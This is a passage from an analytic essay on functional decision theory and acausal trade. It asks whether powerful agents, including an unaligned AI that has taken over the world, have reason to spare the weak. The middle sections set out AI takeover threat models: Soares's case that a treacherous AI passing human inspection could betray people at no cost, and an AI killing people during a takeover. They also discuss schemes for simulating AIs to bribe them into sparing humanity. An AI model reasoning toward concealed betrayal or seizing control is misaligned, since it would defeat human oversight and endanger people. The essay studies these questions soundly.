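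Topper thinks ordinary reasoning already resembles FDT, since people often say "if I think that, they will think it too". He cites a contest in a Danish newspaper, in which 19,196 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, trying to match two thirds of the average. If they had all reasoned alike and counted on it, they would all have chosen 0. The winning number was 21.6, so the average was about 32. People evidently think about what others will think, but they don't all stop after the same number of steps, and a player who chose 0 because she assumed that everyone reasoned as she did would have lost.

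Experiments of this kind can show how often people choose alike and what information changes their minds. They can't show that cooperating is rational, because a choice can be common and still be mistaken. They have a more limited use for an FDT agent, who needs to know whether the people around her reason as she does.

In a 2025 forum comment, Dai, whose updateless theory was a forerunner of FDT, gave his best guess that there is "minimal" logical correlation between humans, so that FDT-style reasoning becomes much like CDT when people apply it to one another. If someone ever worked out the mathematics, he thought, a typical human decision might be linked only to those of the same person's copies in other possible universes. People don't decide by any clean procedure, and their choices are affected by their feelings about risk, their ethical ideas and their views of other people's intentions,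 all of which differ from person to person. Dai relies on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics instead, and hasn't found attempts to ground moral intuitions in FDT-style reasoning very convincing.

Another commenter thought a version of FDT that allowed for degrees of similarity could still do what people want from it. But to justify everyday favours, a link between the agents' decisions would have to be far more likely than the twin payoffs require, which is unlikely if Dai's guess is right. Dai allowed that powerful agents might one day adopt procedures that are easy to reason about, and simulate one another until each could infer the others' decisions from its own. But he warned that this could set off commitment races.

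## Whether the strong have reason to spare the weak, 2018 to 2026

Dai's powerful agents could each do something for the others, but people with no power have little to offer anyone. In the reversed-positions model, the strong also gain almost nothing by helping those who would hardly ever be strong themselves. Since 2018, writers on decision theory have mostly examined this problem through a single case, in which people build an unaligned AI (one that doesn't try to do what its makers want) and it takes complete control of the world. Such an AI might have no use for people, but some writers have argued that it would still have reason to leave them alive.

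### Christiano's simulated civilisations

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked on FairBot, considered the reverse case, in which people hold power first, and asked whether they should ever hand the world to an unaligned AI. He much preferred an aligned AI, because it would leave people free to think further before they did anything irreversible. But he called an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He guessed that an unaligned AI, flourishing by its own standards, would recover about a quarter of the value that people lose by failing to align it. He thought further reflection could change this estimate to zero or to more than 90%.

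Part of his reason was the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty who can offer him nothing, largely because he would have wanted their help if their situations were reversed, and he felt much the same about aliens. He then added an argument from decision theory, using a deliberately implausible way of building an AI:

1. People simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilisation there.
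2. When that civilisation is slightly less advanced than their own, they show it the real world and give it control.
3. If every civilisation does this, each gives up its own world and receives another from whoever is simulating it.

Christiano thought everyone would be much better off with this exchange than with a 10% risk of extinction. An unkind civilisation could cheat by keeping its own world and accepting a second. The simulators would therefore test each civilisation and release only those that would have handed over their own world.

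An updateless agent has reason to adopt this policy, and Christiano thought that even a follower of CDT might, because people cannot tell whether they are outside, deciding whether to release someone, or inside, taking the test. Suppose they think the chance that they are inside is q, and they value control of a world at 1 and the gamble on an aligned AI at 0.9. Being willing to hand over control gains them 1 if they are inside and loses them 0.9 if they are outside, so they should hand it over if q is greater than 0.9 × (1 − q), which means above about 47%. If they also cared about their successors, and valued what those successors would do with the world at 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 29%.

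Christiano noted that the argument depends on how well the simulators can judge intentions and whether a civilisation could look kind and then defect. A reader added that it would be a mistake to release a civilisation that would itself release anyone, as CooperateBot would, because control might then pass to an unkind one. The simulators therefore have to predict how a civilisation would test others. They can't run everything in full, because simulating people who run huge simulations takes even more computing power than those people use. Christiano replied that it would take much less computing power to simulate people who merely believe they have seen the result of a huge computation.

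Another reader asked whether someone who values aliens for their own sake and also follows an updateless decision theory would be counting the golden rule twice. Christiano answered that his intuition came before any distinction between values and decisions. If decision theory explained the intuition, the intuition would be weaker evidence about what he values, and vice versa. Successfully deriving kindness from decision theory would therefore weaken one reason for thinking that we value others intrinsically.

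### Soares's argument

Soares, who had proposed FDT with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 against the hope that an AI following FDT would leave people a few stars in a spirit of cooperation. His example was an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. His argument runs as follows:

1. An FDT agent cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. If someone fills Newcomb's boxes without predicting its choice, it takes both.
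2. The AI therefore gains from sparing people only if someone's behaviour towards it depends on whether it will spare them.
3. The main thing people can do for the AI is release it. To make their decision depend on its later conduct, they must be able to tell what this particular AI will do once it has power.
4. People who do not understand its mind in depth can only guess. An AI that will betray them looks the same to them as one that will keep its word, so they release both or neither.
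5. Betrayal therefore costs the AI nothing, and it keeps everything.

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the AI will give them half the universe. Their expected share is a quarter, which may seem better than waiting for a rival laboratory to release something worse. But a treacherous AI that passes the same inspection gets the whole universe instead of half.

A short calculation shows how much discernment people would need. Let a be the chance that they release an AI that will betray them, and let a + d be the chance that they release an otherwise identical one that will keep its word by giving them a share k of the universe. Keeping its word pays only if (a + d)(1 − k) is greater than a, or

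d > ak / (1 − k).

If a and k are both one half, d would have to exceed 0.5 for the AI to have a net reason to be honest. It would have none even if people released every honest AI and only half of the treacherous ones.

People could ask for much less, such as a single star system, which Soares put at roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. If a is one half, d need only exceed 5 × 10⁻²⁵. Soares claimed that human judgement is less reliable than even that, although the claim seems reckless. He granted that people would generally be more likely to approve of kind AIs than of unkind ones, but what matters to this AI is whether they would have noticed a difference in its own future conduct. Once in power, it could study them with enormous resources and become almost certain that they had looked in the wrong place. He estimated that it would need evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses.

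This does not conflict with the FDT agent's refusal to update. The AI can adopt in advance a policy of rewarding people who successfully checked its intentions, but not those who merely hoped for the best, and then find out whether anyone checked.

Soares thought that anyone able to check would have little need to trade, because they could use the same understanding to build an unconditionally kind AI. They would also have to work out how much the AI was really offering and describe what they wanted in terms it would interpret correctly. This makes bargaining a poor substitute for alignment, but it doesn't rule out somebody else rewarding the AI for sparing them.

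Soares compares people who release an AI on a guess to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An FDT agent defects against the rock if it expects to meet no one else. It might spare the rock if it also expected to meet others who would refuse to deal with anyone who exploits rocks. Suppose these others make up a share c of the parties it meets, and the rest are rocks. With Critch's payoffs, an agent who cooperates with everyone gets 2 each time. One who exploits the rocks gets 3 from them and 1 from the others, or 3 − 2c on average. Sparing the rocks is therefore better if c is more than one half.

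Soares accepted that such a population is possible, but doubted that ours is one. He also thought the AI would weigh the parties by what they have to offer. If helpless people stand to lose half the universe to the AI, those who object to its treatment of them must together offer it more than half the universe. He allowed that aliens might one day buy stored scans of human brains from the AI, out of compassion for human beings, and give the people somewhere to live. The AI would still be selling the scans to get more paperclips.

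### Payment from worlds where people kept control

Other humans are obvious candidates to reward an AI for sparing people. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, there may be branches of the universe in which people kept control of AI, and they could make paperclips there for an AI that spares people here. David Matolcsi (2024) reports in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that Soares grudgingly agreed this might work when a reader suggested it.

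Suppose that people keep control in a fraction p of worlds and offer the AI a share s of their resources there. In return, it must give people a share k of the resources in the worlds it controls. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as many paperclips are always twice as good, gains from accepting if

ps > (1 − p)k.

If p is 0.2 and people ask for one millionth, s must exceed four millionths. The price rises quickly as p falls:

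| Fraction of worlds in which people keep control | Share they must offer to secure one millionth elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 millionth |
| 0.2 | 4 millionths |
| 0.01 | 99 millionths |
| 0.0001 | 1% |
| 0.000001 | practically everything |

The people making the offer must be able to predict what the AI would do. If they reward 90% of the AIs that would spare people but also 30% of those that would not, sparing people raises an AI's chance of a reward by only 60 percentage points. If p is 0.2, the offer must then rise from four millionths to almost seven.

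The AI and the people must also roughly agree on p. If the people think p is 0.2 but the AI thinks it is 0.001, an offer of four millionths is far less than the 999 millionths the AI would want.

The deal also requires that no one else has made the AI a better offer. Soares imagined an AI in another branch offering two planets' worth of paperclips if this AI uses its last planet to make staples. Matolcsi answered that an AI with linear values wouldn't give up two planets to gain one, while many people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth. That answer is good if AIs have linear values, but an AI with diminishing returns could offer as much as people can.

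The calculation also works only if the AI still gives weight to the worlds in which people won. It has reason to do so if those worlds are real branches and it wants paperclips in all of them. But a probability of 20% may reflect only our ignorance about a single outcome. In that case, an AI that has taken power knows that people lost, and only an updateless AI would still give weight to the possibility that they won.

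Soares argued that a person may reasonably give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20% of branches, because success may depend on facts about computer science that are the same in all of them. If people needed 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, p would be about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. Soares concluded that the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the others even with all their matter. That conclusion depends on how many stars there are. If a star is one part in 10²² of the available resources, the survivors would need nearly four times what they have. With Soares's earlier figure of one part in 10²⁴, they could buy one with about 4% of their resources.

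Commenters on Matolcsi's post doubted that the odds could be so extreme. They pointed out that a single quantum event can decide which child a couple conceives, and that researchers might fall ill or governments change course. They argued that if all such accidents together made a difference of only 2⁻⁷⁵, one person's work on AI safety could hardly make a larger one, and Soares would do better to buy mosquito nets. Soares replied that he had meant the figure to apply just before the end. He said that 75 quantum events fifty years earlier would very probably be enough to save humanity, since they could change who was born. His best guess was that more than 75 would be needed if they occurred today, but he said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

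The choice of date determines which survivors would give up resources for the rescue. Branches that separated recently contain nearly the same people, who may care a great deal about their doubles, but few of those branches may have survived. Branches that separated long ago include more survivors, but they have many other lost populations to rescue. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also suggests that branches with a low quantum weight may deserve less weight in our decisions, so the mere existence of other branches might not add anything to the case.

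Soares also objected that the survivors could not know which AI to compensate, because some AIs would want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that the survivors could estimate how common each kind of AI is and divide the compensation in the same proportions. If one AI in a hundred wants paperclips, a hundredth of the compensation goes to making paperclips, but paperclip makers also have to spare people in only a hundredth of the lost worlds. The two fractions cancel out, so the condition stays the same.

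The trade cannot increase the total resources that serve human purposes. With p at 0.2 and an offer of five millionths, people give up an average of one millionth across all worlds and get back 0.8 millionths. Anyone who valued resources linearly would refuse the trade. The offer makes sense only to people who think saving the last planet in a lost world matters much more than having one more planet in a world where they already own galaxies. Matolcsi said he would make the trade because he does not want his friends and their children to die. He needed only a small minority to feel the same way. The trade works only if someone with resources cares about the people the AI could kill, even if the AI cares about no one.

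### Three grounds for trade

One reader of Soares's argument hoped that an updateless AI would go back even further, to a point at which it was uncertain which agent it was. It would then choose a policy without knowing whether it was going to want paperclips or human happiness. Another reader replied by separating this idea from two other forms of acausal trade:

| Basis of the trade | Why the AI would spare people | What has to be true |
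|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Others may examine a model of it and reward it | They can model it well enough, and they want people to survive |
| Evidential cooperation | Its choice is evidence of how distant agents treat its values | Many distant agents decide as it does, and some of them want people to survive |
| Uncertainty about its own values | It might have had human values | It sets aside its knowledge of what it wants |

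The second reader thought choice under uncertainty about one's own values was the least likely of the three. An AI that already knows it wants paperclips has no obvious incentive to choose as though it didn't know. If it did set that knowledge aside, the values it would expect to have might differ from those that agents across the universe actually have. Evidential cooperation requires much less, since any theory that recommends cooperating with a twin can support it. And if two agents are alike enough to set aside their values together, they may already be alike enough to trade without doing so.

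The first reader did not claim that an AI would probably reason this way. In a passage quoted in the discussion, Christiano was unsure how far back an updateless agent should go. He was happy to judge decisions by roughly what he had believed in 2012, but he wondered whether to go back further, to a state of ignorance about his own values or even about arithmetic. The theory does not specify how far back to go, but the answer determines whether updateless choice leads to a bargain between agents with fixed aims or to something close to impartial concern for all of them.

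### Rewards in a simulation

Matolcsi's own proposal does not need the AI to be updateless. If people succeed in building aligned AI, they later simulate many societies on the verge of building AI, convincingly enough to fool an AI that has only just taken power. The simulators give this AI ten real planets if it avoids harming the people in the simulation and alters its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that refuses can expect at best a computer to run on.

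An AI in the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability that it is. If the AI spares the Earth, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one if it isn't, so complying is worthwhile if 10q is greater than 1 − q, or q is above one in eleven. The AI can reach this conclusion under CDT, because in a simulation its behaviour would cause the simulators to reward it.

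Soares had already rejected several cruder schemes. In one, people ask the AI for half the universe and promise to use a little of it to simulate and reward AIs that share. If they spend 1% of the universe on paperclips, an AI that agrees ends up with 51%, while one that refuses keeps 100%. In another, people threaten to create copies of the AI and make them suffer, but an FDT agent has reason to ignore such threats, as it does blackmail. Matolcsi avoids both problems by asking for much less than he offers, drawing the payment from worlds where people won, and leaving even uncooperative AIs no worse off than if nobody had simulated them.

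He admitted that sparing people might set an AI back mainly by delaying it, because it could expand faster if it started by turning the whole Earth into a factory. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. After allowing for aliens expanding towards us, he estimated the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million per year. He thought people could easily offer the AI one part in ten million. By the formula above, that would make up for a year's delay if people keep control in more than one world in eleven.

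One objection was that an AI that had won could run simulations too, filling them with young AIs and rewarding those that ignored people. If it usually wins, it would have far more resources for this than the human survivors. The critic thought a sensible AI would ignore the number of simulations and consider only how likely people were to win and how much they would give it in return. Soares agreed that the simulations made no difference. Matolcsi accepted this for an updateless AI that maximises expected value, but thought the first AI to seize power might reason more simply, by asking whether it was probably in a simulation.

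Bostrom gives an example that shows why counting simulations is risky. A fair quantum coin decides whether a simulator will exist, and if one does, it runs vast numbers of simulations. If only one outcome happens, we might think there is about a 50% chance that we are simulated, provided we do not treat our own existence as evidence for the outcome with more observers. Running more simulations would not raise that figure. If both outcomes happen in different branches, nearly all observers are simulated, and someone who simply counted them would be almost certain that she was too. Whether an AI spares people could therefore depend on which method it uses.

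The survivors must also be willing to hand over the planets later. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now, because he feared that after a million years of safety he would no longer think ten planets a fair trade. Other participants doubted that he could. A child may vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, but the adult will probably ignore the vow. The survivors are in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker once he is home, except that nobody is reading their faces to predict whether they will keep their promise. One participant answered that the AI would not know whether they would keep it either, and might put the chance at one half, which would weaken the offer without making it worthless.

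Even if the arrangement worked, it would protect people only after the AI had secured power. Matolcsi expected the AI to kill people during the takeover if this helped it win, because a chance at a whole universe is worth much more to it than ten planets. He also thought that some AIs would dismiss the idea of a simulation, and that others would want things too terrible for people to supply. Other writers have since linked to his proposal in posts on deaths from an AI takeover (September 2025) and on whether reward-seeking AIs would respond to distant incentives (February 2026).

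### Karma tests

If people lose because aligning an AI is mathematically too hard, they lose in every branch, and nobody is left in any of them to reward an AI for sparing people. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) tries to address this case by proposing that a very advanced civilisation could simulate creatures and edit their thoughts so that false mathematics seems proven to them. The creatures could not rely on their own proof that they were bound to win, because the simulators might have planted it.

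Such a civilisation could make an agent believe it had absolute power and then watch how it treated those weaker than itself. If the agent was kind, the simulators would introduce themselves and give it more resources in the real world. If it was harsh, they would be less generous but would not punish it severely, since they might be in a test themselves. Any agent that seems to rule its universe would then have some reason to be kind. The weak would have a motive to run these tests if they ever gained power, because the possibility of a test might protect others in their position.

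The essay suggested that an AI might set aside 0.0000001% of the universe, or one part in a billion, for weaker beings. With 10²² stars within reach, that would still be ten trillion stars. Suppose the AI assigns a chance c to being in a test whose designers would reward kindness with as much as it already has, and a chance c′ to being in one whose designers would give the same reward for the opposite behaviour. Kindness then benefits the AI on average if c exceeds c′ by slightly more than one in a billion.

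It is hard to show that c is greater than c′. Soares had asked of an earlier proposal why simulators should reward an AI for kindness to people, when they might just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals efficiently or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Increasing the reward does not solve this problem. The essay mentions rewards as large as a googolplex times more paperclips, but if c′ were greater, a reward of that size would be an equally strong reason for cruelty.

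A commenter objected that a powerful civilisation with no alignment problem would have no reason to run such tests, and that if a few humans ran them to influence an AI, this would give the AI very little evidence about what happens elsewhere. The author replied that any civilisation might run them if it contained a conflict that one side feared losing completely. This reply gives a motive but no estimate of how many civilisations would act on it.

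Matolcsi asked how the AI could know whom it was supposed to protect, since the simulators might care about octopuses, or might be crystal creatures who want nobody to break rocks. The author answered that the universe has room for all weaker agents. Matolcsi found the idea of an agent fairly natural in ordinary circumstances, but noted that an AI that distrusts logic cannot rely on its sense of what is natural. He added that it also cannot assume cruelty is rare on the grounds that evolution seldom favours it, because beings in a world with different logic might not have evolved. He preferred to begin with nearby branches, where each side can guess what the other wants, and to extend the trade gradually. He thought trades across different logics were worth attempting eventually, but saw a decent chance that they would not work at all.

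Other writers on LessWrong have made a similar argument without false mathematics. They say a strong agent who spares the weak can hope that a still stronger agent, following the same rule, will spare her. One critic asked what would hold an alliance of such agents together, and whether people are trading in this way with mosquitoes or buffalo. A defender replied that members would need to be very good at finding out how others had behaved. Soares's condition applies here too. The strong agent gains only if someone stronger would treat her differently because of what she did, so an agent certain that nobody was stronger would have no such reason to be kind.

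### Acausal normalcy

Critch, who had adapted FairBot to limited searches, argued in 2023 that discussions of acausal trade rely too much on simulations and on bargains between two parties. He thought it would be more efficient for civilisations to reason about which norms nearly all of them could accept. He called the result acausal normalcy and suggested that human moral philosophy already resembles this reasoning.

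It may seem circular for each civilisation to support a norm only if the others will. Critch answered with a result known as Payor's lemma, which is simpler than Löb's theorem. As before, □x means that there is a proof of x. Suppose we can prove that if □(□x → x), then x. The lemma states that we can then prove x itself:

1. If x is true, then "if □x, then x" is true as well.
2. Therefore, if there is a proof of x, there is a proof of "if □x, then x".
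3. By assumption, if there is a proof of "if □x, then x", then x.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if □x, then x.
5. We have just proved "if □x, then x", so there is a proof of it.
6. From steps 3 and 5, x.

Let x be the statement that every civilisation keeps a certain norm. Suppose each civilisation will keep the norm if it finds a proof that x is true if x is provable. The lemma then implies that they all keep it, without having to simulate one another.

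Critch thought that norms of respecting boundaries were especially likely to be common. A boundary may be a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, and respecting it means seeking the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing. Living things need boundaries to exist, so he expected very different kinds of beings to understand why they matter. He also thought few species would agree to a norm under which they should not exist.

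If an AI accepted these norms, it would have reason not to destroy people. But the lemma applies to any norm whose supporters meet the condition, so it does not show which norm they will adopt. A group of powerful civilisations could use the same reasoning to support a norm of respecting only one another's boundaries. The norm would protect the weak only if enough of the strong either cared about them or feared becoming weak themselves.

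Critch did not claim that his norms would protect humanity from AI. People often fail to follow them, and he strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. A reader of his essay added that beings seem less interested in cooperating as they become more powerful. Even powerful beings may be unsure how they rank, and some others may punish wrongdoing out of pride or honour even when doing so harms them, but the reader saw no reason to expect these pressures to exactly offset the advantage of being stronger. The reader therefore expected the moral norms of the powerful to count for more in any general agreement than those of the weak.

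## Whether conditional concern is moral concern, 2022 to 2026

If the parties predict one another well and their choices vary together, so that the trades work, each party has reason to give weight to the interests of people who would have given weight to hers in other circumstances. This attitude can be called counterfactual moral concern. Someone who has it may help strangers and keep her promises, and an onlooker could easily take her for someone who values others.

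### Care, cooperation and deference

In 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished three ways of being altruistic towards someone:

| | What one cares about | What it supports | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Care** | Her welfare, as one judges it oneself | Promoting happiness, relieving suffering | Those much less capable than oneself, such as infants and animals |
| **Cooperation** | Her ability to achieve her goals, as she defines them | Honesty, fairness, keeping to rules | Those about as capable as oneself |
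| **Deference** | Obeying her | Loyalty, humility, respect for authority | Trustworthy people who are much more capable |

Ngo thought that FDT could rederive many aspects of cooperation, including keeping one's commitments and sometimes honouring commitments one would have made but did not. Deference is even easier to derive, since anyone who fully trusts a wiser adviser has reason to follow the advice.

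Ngo was much less sure about care. Choosing updatelessly is close to making commitments before knowing who one will be, and an agent that chooses this way might come to care about others because care is useful. Ngo called this only "an interesting pointer in that direction". He didn't know how far back an updateless agent should go, or what it would mean to make commitments before having any values. In his own ethics, the welfare of everyone who exists or might exist matters for its own sake, and cooperation and deference are means.

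Care and cooperation can require different things. Ngo pointed out that animals eat things that poison them and run in front of cars, so someone who only helped a hen do what it was trying to do might get it killed. A reader answered that keeping an animal off the road serves its own wish not to be run over. That is reasonable, but someone else has to work out what the hen would want if it understood cars.

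### Helping because it pays

Leake, in *tamsin leake's shortform*, describes people who learn that some decision theories support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and conclude that they want things only for themselves and that their altruism is only this kind of cooperation. Leake allows that this may be true of some people but expects that most are wrong about their own values. Such cooperation depends on how much power the other party has and lasts only while it is useful. Leake cares about others intrinsically and thinks that real altruism belongs in the utility function that a decision theory is used to maximize.

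A critic of Gauthier imagines a bored egoist who beats up a homeless man asleep in an alley and gets away with it. If morality rests on bargains, the attacker has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, like saving too little for retirement, and the victim's pain matters only because it helps to explain what the attacker loses. But a guilty man feels guilty about the pain, and people don't blame someone who neglects his pension the way they blame someone who commits an assault. The critic adds that, on the bargaining view, a machine with no consciousness could have the same kind of claim as the homeless man if it were useful to deal with, even if its only demand was that nobody bring gummy bears into a certain patch of desert.

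The difference shows when two people's choices are not linked. Suppose, as before, that helping someone costs me 10 and brings him 50, and let m be the amount by which my being a helper raises the chance that he would help me. If I count only my own good, I stop helping when I learn that m is 0, but if I also give his good three tenths of the weight of my own, helping is still worth 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5 to me.

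An FDT agent's cooperation is more stable than the objection suggests. She keeps cooperating after her partner has done his part, as when she pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem once she is safe. But she stops if she discovers that her partner's choice never depended on hers.

The critic of Gauthier also offers a partial defence. If a person's reasons depend on what he cares about, a morality of bargains may give an egoist a reason to leave the homeless man alone, whereas a morality of care gives him none. This counts in favour of using bargains to restrain egoists, although an egoist restrained in this way still doesn't care about the man.

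Conditional policies might also lead people to care unconditionally. Ngo suggested that people value honesty for its own sake because this was the most robust way for evolution to make them cooperate. Love may have begun as a strategy for building relationships, but most people would still want it in the world if it stopped being useful. Giving other people's wishes some weight directly may also take less thought than tracing every favour back to a bargain. All this depends on human psychology, and an AI that wanted only paperclips might keep calculating. A person who does come to care unconditionally goes on helping when m is 0. She passes the objector's test, but her concern is no longer conditional, and the bargain explains only how she came to have it.

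It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of concern someone has. In a LessWrong dispute about parents, one side held that they value their children's good as well as their own. The other held that parents value only their own good, but look after their children because natural selection has left only parents whose way of deciding leads them to do so. The first side objected that a parent's choices can reveal concern for a child, whereas the supposed underlying selfishness would be hard to measure even in principle. The objection is a good one, because if a mother makes the sacrifices of a loving parent and feels as one does, calling her fundamentally selfish explains nothing further about her.

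### Those who cannot take part

An infant can't predict what I would do or adopt a policy of returning my help, and neither can many animals or some people with severe cognitive disabilities. So m is zero for them, however much they would gain. Philosophers who defend animals often argue that anyone who denies moral status to a cow because it can't reason must also deny it to an infant. A defender of counterfactual moral concern could consistently exclude both, but few people would accept that result.

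Being able to reason isn't enough either. *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) gives the example of a king asked to sign an agreement forbidding oppression. He can oppress many people and almost nobody can oppress him, so he has no selfish reason to sign. Gauthier's critic describes two men, Big and Little, who can each have one happy day or give the other man two. Big can also have three happy days by burning Little alive. Cooperating would give Big only two, so if he is an egoist he burns Little, even though Little is able to keep a bargain. A small advantage would be enough, since Big would burn Little for 1.2 happy days if Little could offer only 1.1.

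One reply is that the trading partners may care about those left out. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* says there is a single best compromise between all the values in the universe, and that a person's own values should affect what she does only very slightly. Even someone indifferent to hens would then have to give them some weight. Suppose everyone counts a person's good in full, and those who care about hens have a tenth of the total weight and count a hen's good half as much as a person's. If nobody else counts a hen's good at all, the compromise gives it one twentieth of the weight of a person's.

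The hen's share depends on who else takes part. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* acknowledged that beings who want others to be miserable might outweigh those who don't. The share also depends on who counts as one of the weak. Matolcsi warned that there would no longer be room for everyone if an AI had to be kind to agents that do not exist yet.

Trades can also harm outsiders. *Moral Trade*, an essay on exchanges between people with different moral views, raises the question of whether such a trade could be bad from the perspective of people outside it. If one person wants cheap eggs and another wants more woodland, they might agree to crowd the hens into smaller sheds and plant trees on the land they save. Nothing in the trade protects the hens unless one of the two people cares about them for their own sake.

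Another reply is to imagine the excluded being with the power to choose. This is easiest with an infant, whose obvious counterpart is the adult she will usually become. It is much harder with a hen. If the hen keeps a hen's mind, it won't help a stranded traveller even if it has the means. If it gains a mind that can weigh the traveller's interests, it becomes a different creature with different interests, and the trade is with that creature. The same method could also include a rock, by imagining one that reasons and would prefer not to be broken. The natural reason to include the hen and leave out the rock is that a hen can suffer, but that reason is based on care and has nothing to do with trade.

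A milder form of the problem arises with people in the distant future. One forum commenter accepted that it can make sense to help someone who would have helped you by similar reasoning, but noted that future people may be heavily modified. It might then be very unlikely that he could have been born as one of them and still be himself in the relevant sense, so his position and theirs would not be symmetrical.

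### Choosing behind a veil

*Cooperation Un-Veiled* describes a classic way to get the king to sign. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew who they would be. *Are we in an Original Position regarding the interests of our descendants?* points out that the economist John Harsanyi had developed the idea earlier.

The two versions differ in how the parties handle their ignorance. Harsanyi's parties reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, so they choose the rules with the highest average benefit. Rawls's parties choose the rules that make the worst position as good as possible. Suppose one set of rules gives nine people 10 each and a tenth person 1, while another gives all ten people 8. Harsanyi's parties choose the first, which has an average of 9.1. Rawls's parties choose the second, because its worst position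 gets 8 rather than 1.

Both versions protect an infant because they assume the chooser might turn out to be anyone, including someone who can't choose. In the model of reversed positions, a policy of helping was worthwhile only if r, my chance of being the strong party, was low enough and the link m was high enough. Behind Harsanyi's veil, with two positions, r is one half no matter how powerful I really am, and m is 1 because a single choice settles what the strong party will do, whoever that turns out to be. If helping takes 10 from the strong party and gives 50 to the weak one, the policy is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 10 = 20, even if the weak party is an infant. In counterfactual trade, r and m depend on the facts, and with an infant r is high and m is low.

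The veil of ignorance protects a hen only if the chooser might turn out to be a hen. Neither way of handling ignorance determines whether she might, so someone still has to specify who counts as "anyone".

A person who knows who she is may also refuse to go behind the veil. The commenter who wrote about future people asked why he should do so, and added that a superintelligent AI acting for him would discover any sound argument for it anyway. Philosophers also dispute Harsanyi's premise. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman argues that the version the philosopher Lara Buchak relies on is untenable.

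The parties in this kind of theory need not care about one another. They choose impartially because they don't know whose interests they are protecting. The king knows which interests are his, so their choice can matter to him only if he already accepts some reason to be impartial. An updateless agent could put herself in the parties' position by treating her own identity and values as observations, but FDT does not require this.

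In a paper accepted in 2025, the Oxford philosopher Mogensen combines the veil of ignorance with evidential reasoning to explain what justice requires between generations, a well-known difficulty for theories that use the veil. His parties judge a decision by how good the news of it would be, without assuming that it causes anything. Nobody can affect how much earlier generations saved, but a decision to save for one's descendants may be evidence that one's ancestors decided the same way. The parties' impartiality still comes from the veil rather than from the evidential reasoning.

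### What FDT leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to pursue one's ends. The V in their formula can measure the number of paperclips or the welfare of every creature that can suffer, without changing the rest of the formula. An egoist who follows FDT perfectly therefore makes no mistake by its standards.

An FDT agent gives her own body no special place when she decides, but her utility function may still favor her. A commenter on Soares's argument about unaligned AI proposed, on intuition, removing that favoritism too, which would produce a compassionate version of the theory.

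It doesn't follow from FDT that an agent should value others. She has a reason to consider every place where her decision function runs, because doing so gets her more of what she already wants, but she has no similar reason to want different things.

Removing the self from a wish might achieve little, as an example of Leake's shows. Suppose that Leake's only ultimate wish is "I want to go on a rollercoaster". An AI that shared this wish would want Tamsin Leake to go on a rollercoaster, and would have no wish to ride one itself. The wish no longer contains the word "I", but it ranks all possible worlds as before and still favours one person. To reach concern for everyone, the agent also needs the premise that nobody's good matters more because of whose it is. Some writers try to support that premise with theories of personal identity on which the boundary between people is not fundamental,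 but those theories would need their own defence.

The commenter said that he had spent only about ten hours on the idea and that it might be crazy. He had no argument that an AI would need compassion to become powerful, and he thought an ordinary FDT agent might see no reason to change on reflection. If so, people could count on AI being compassionate only if they worked out such a theory and built systems that follow it. Another participant weakly disagreed, because it was hard to say whether an AI would move towards compassion as it became much more coherent.

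Agents with different preferences can also behave as though they had different decision theories. Economists who model how preferences evolve have described an agent called *Homo moralis*. She gives a weight k to what she would earn if both players did what she does, and 1 − k to what she will actually earn. With the payoffs in Critch's game, she cooperates whenever k is greater than one half, whatever she expects the other player to do. Unlike a self-interested FDT agent, she would keep cooperating if she learned that the two of them shared no function, so her motive is more stable. But she values acting as everyone should, which is different from valuing the other player, whose winnings have no weight in her calculation.

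### "What if everyone did that?"

FDT has a clearer moral use for someone who already cares about others. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* starts from act consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best expected consequences. Such a theory needs an account of what is good and a decision theory for dealing with uncertainty. The paper keeps the account of the good, replaces CDT with FDT, and calls the result generalized act consequentialism:

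Value of act a = the sum, over every state of the world s, of P(s would hold if my procedure returned a) × G(a, s)

Here G(a, s) is how good it would be, morally, if the agent did a in state s.

Molly, for example, thinks that Stephen would do more than Leopold for general welfare as president. Her vote is very unlikely to decide the election and getting to the polls is inconvenient, so under ordinary act consequentialism she may be right to stay at home. But if she asks what would happen if everyone who decides as she does stayed at home, she votes. Topper likewise finds support in FDT for the common reply that if everyone thought like that, nobody would vote.

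Rule consequentialists try to answer the same question by judging rules. In the philosopher Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation absorbed it. He sets this majority at 90% rather than 100% because a society in which everybody had absorbed the code would need no rules for dealing with offenders. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* objects that the figure is arbitrary, and that Molly wants to know how to do her part now, not what would happen if people taught the next generation to stay at home.

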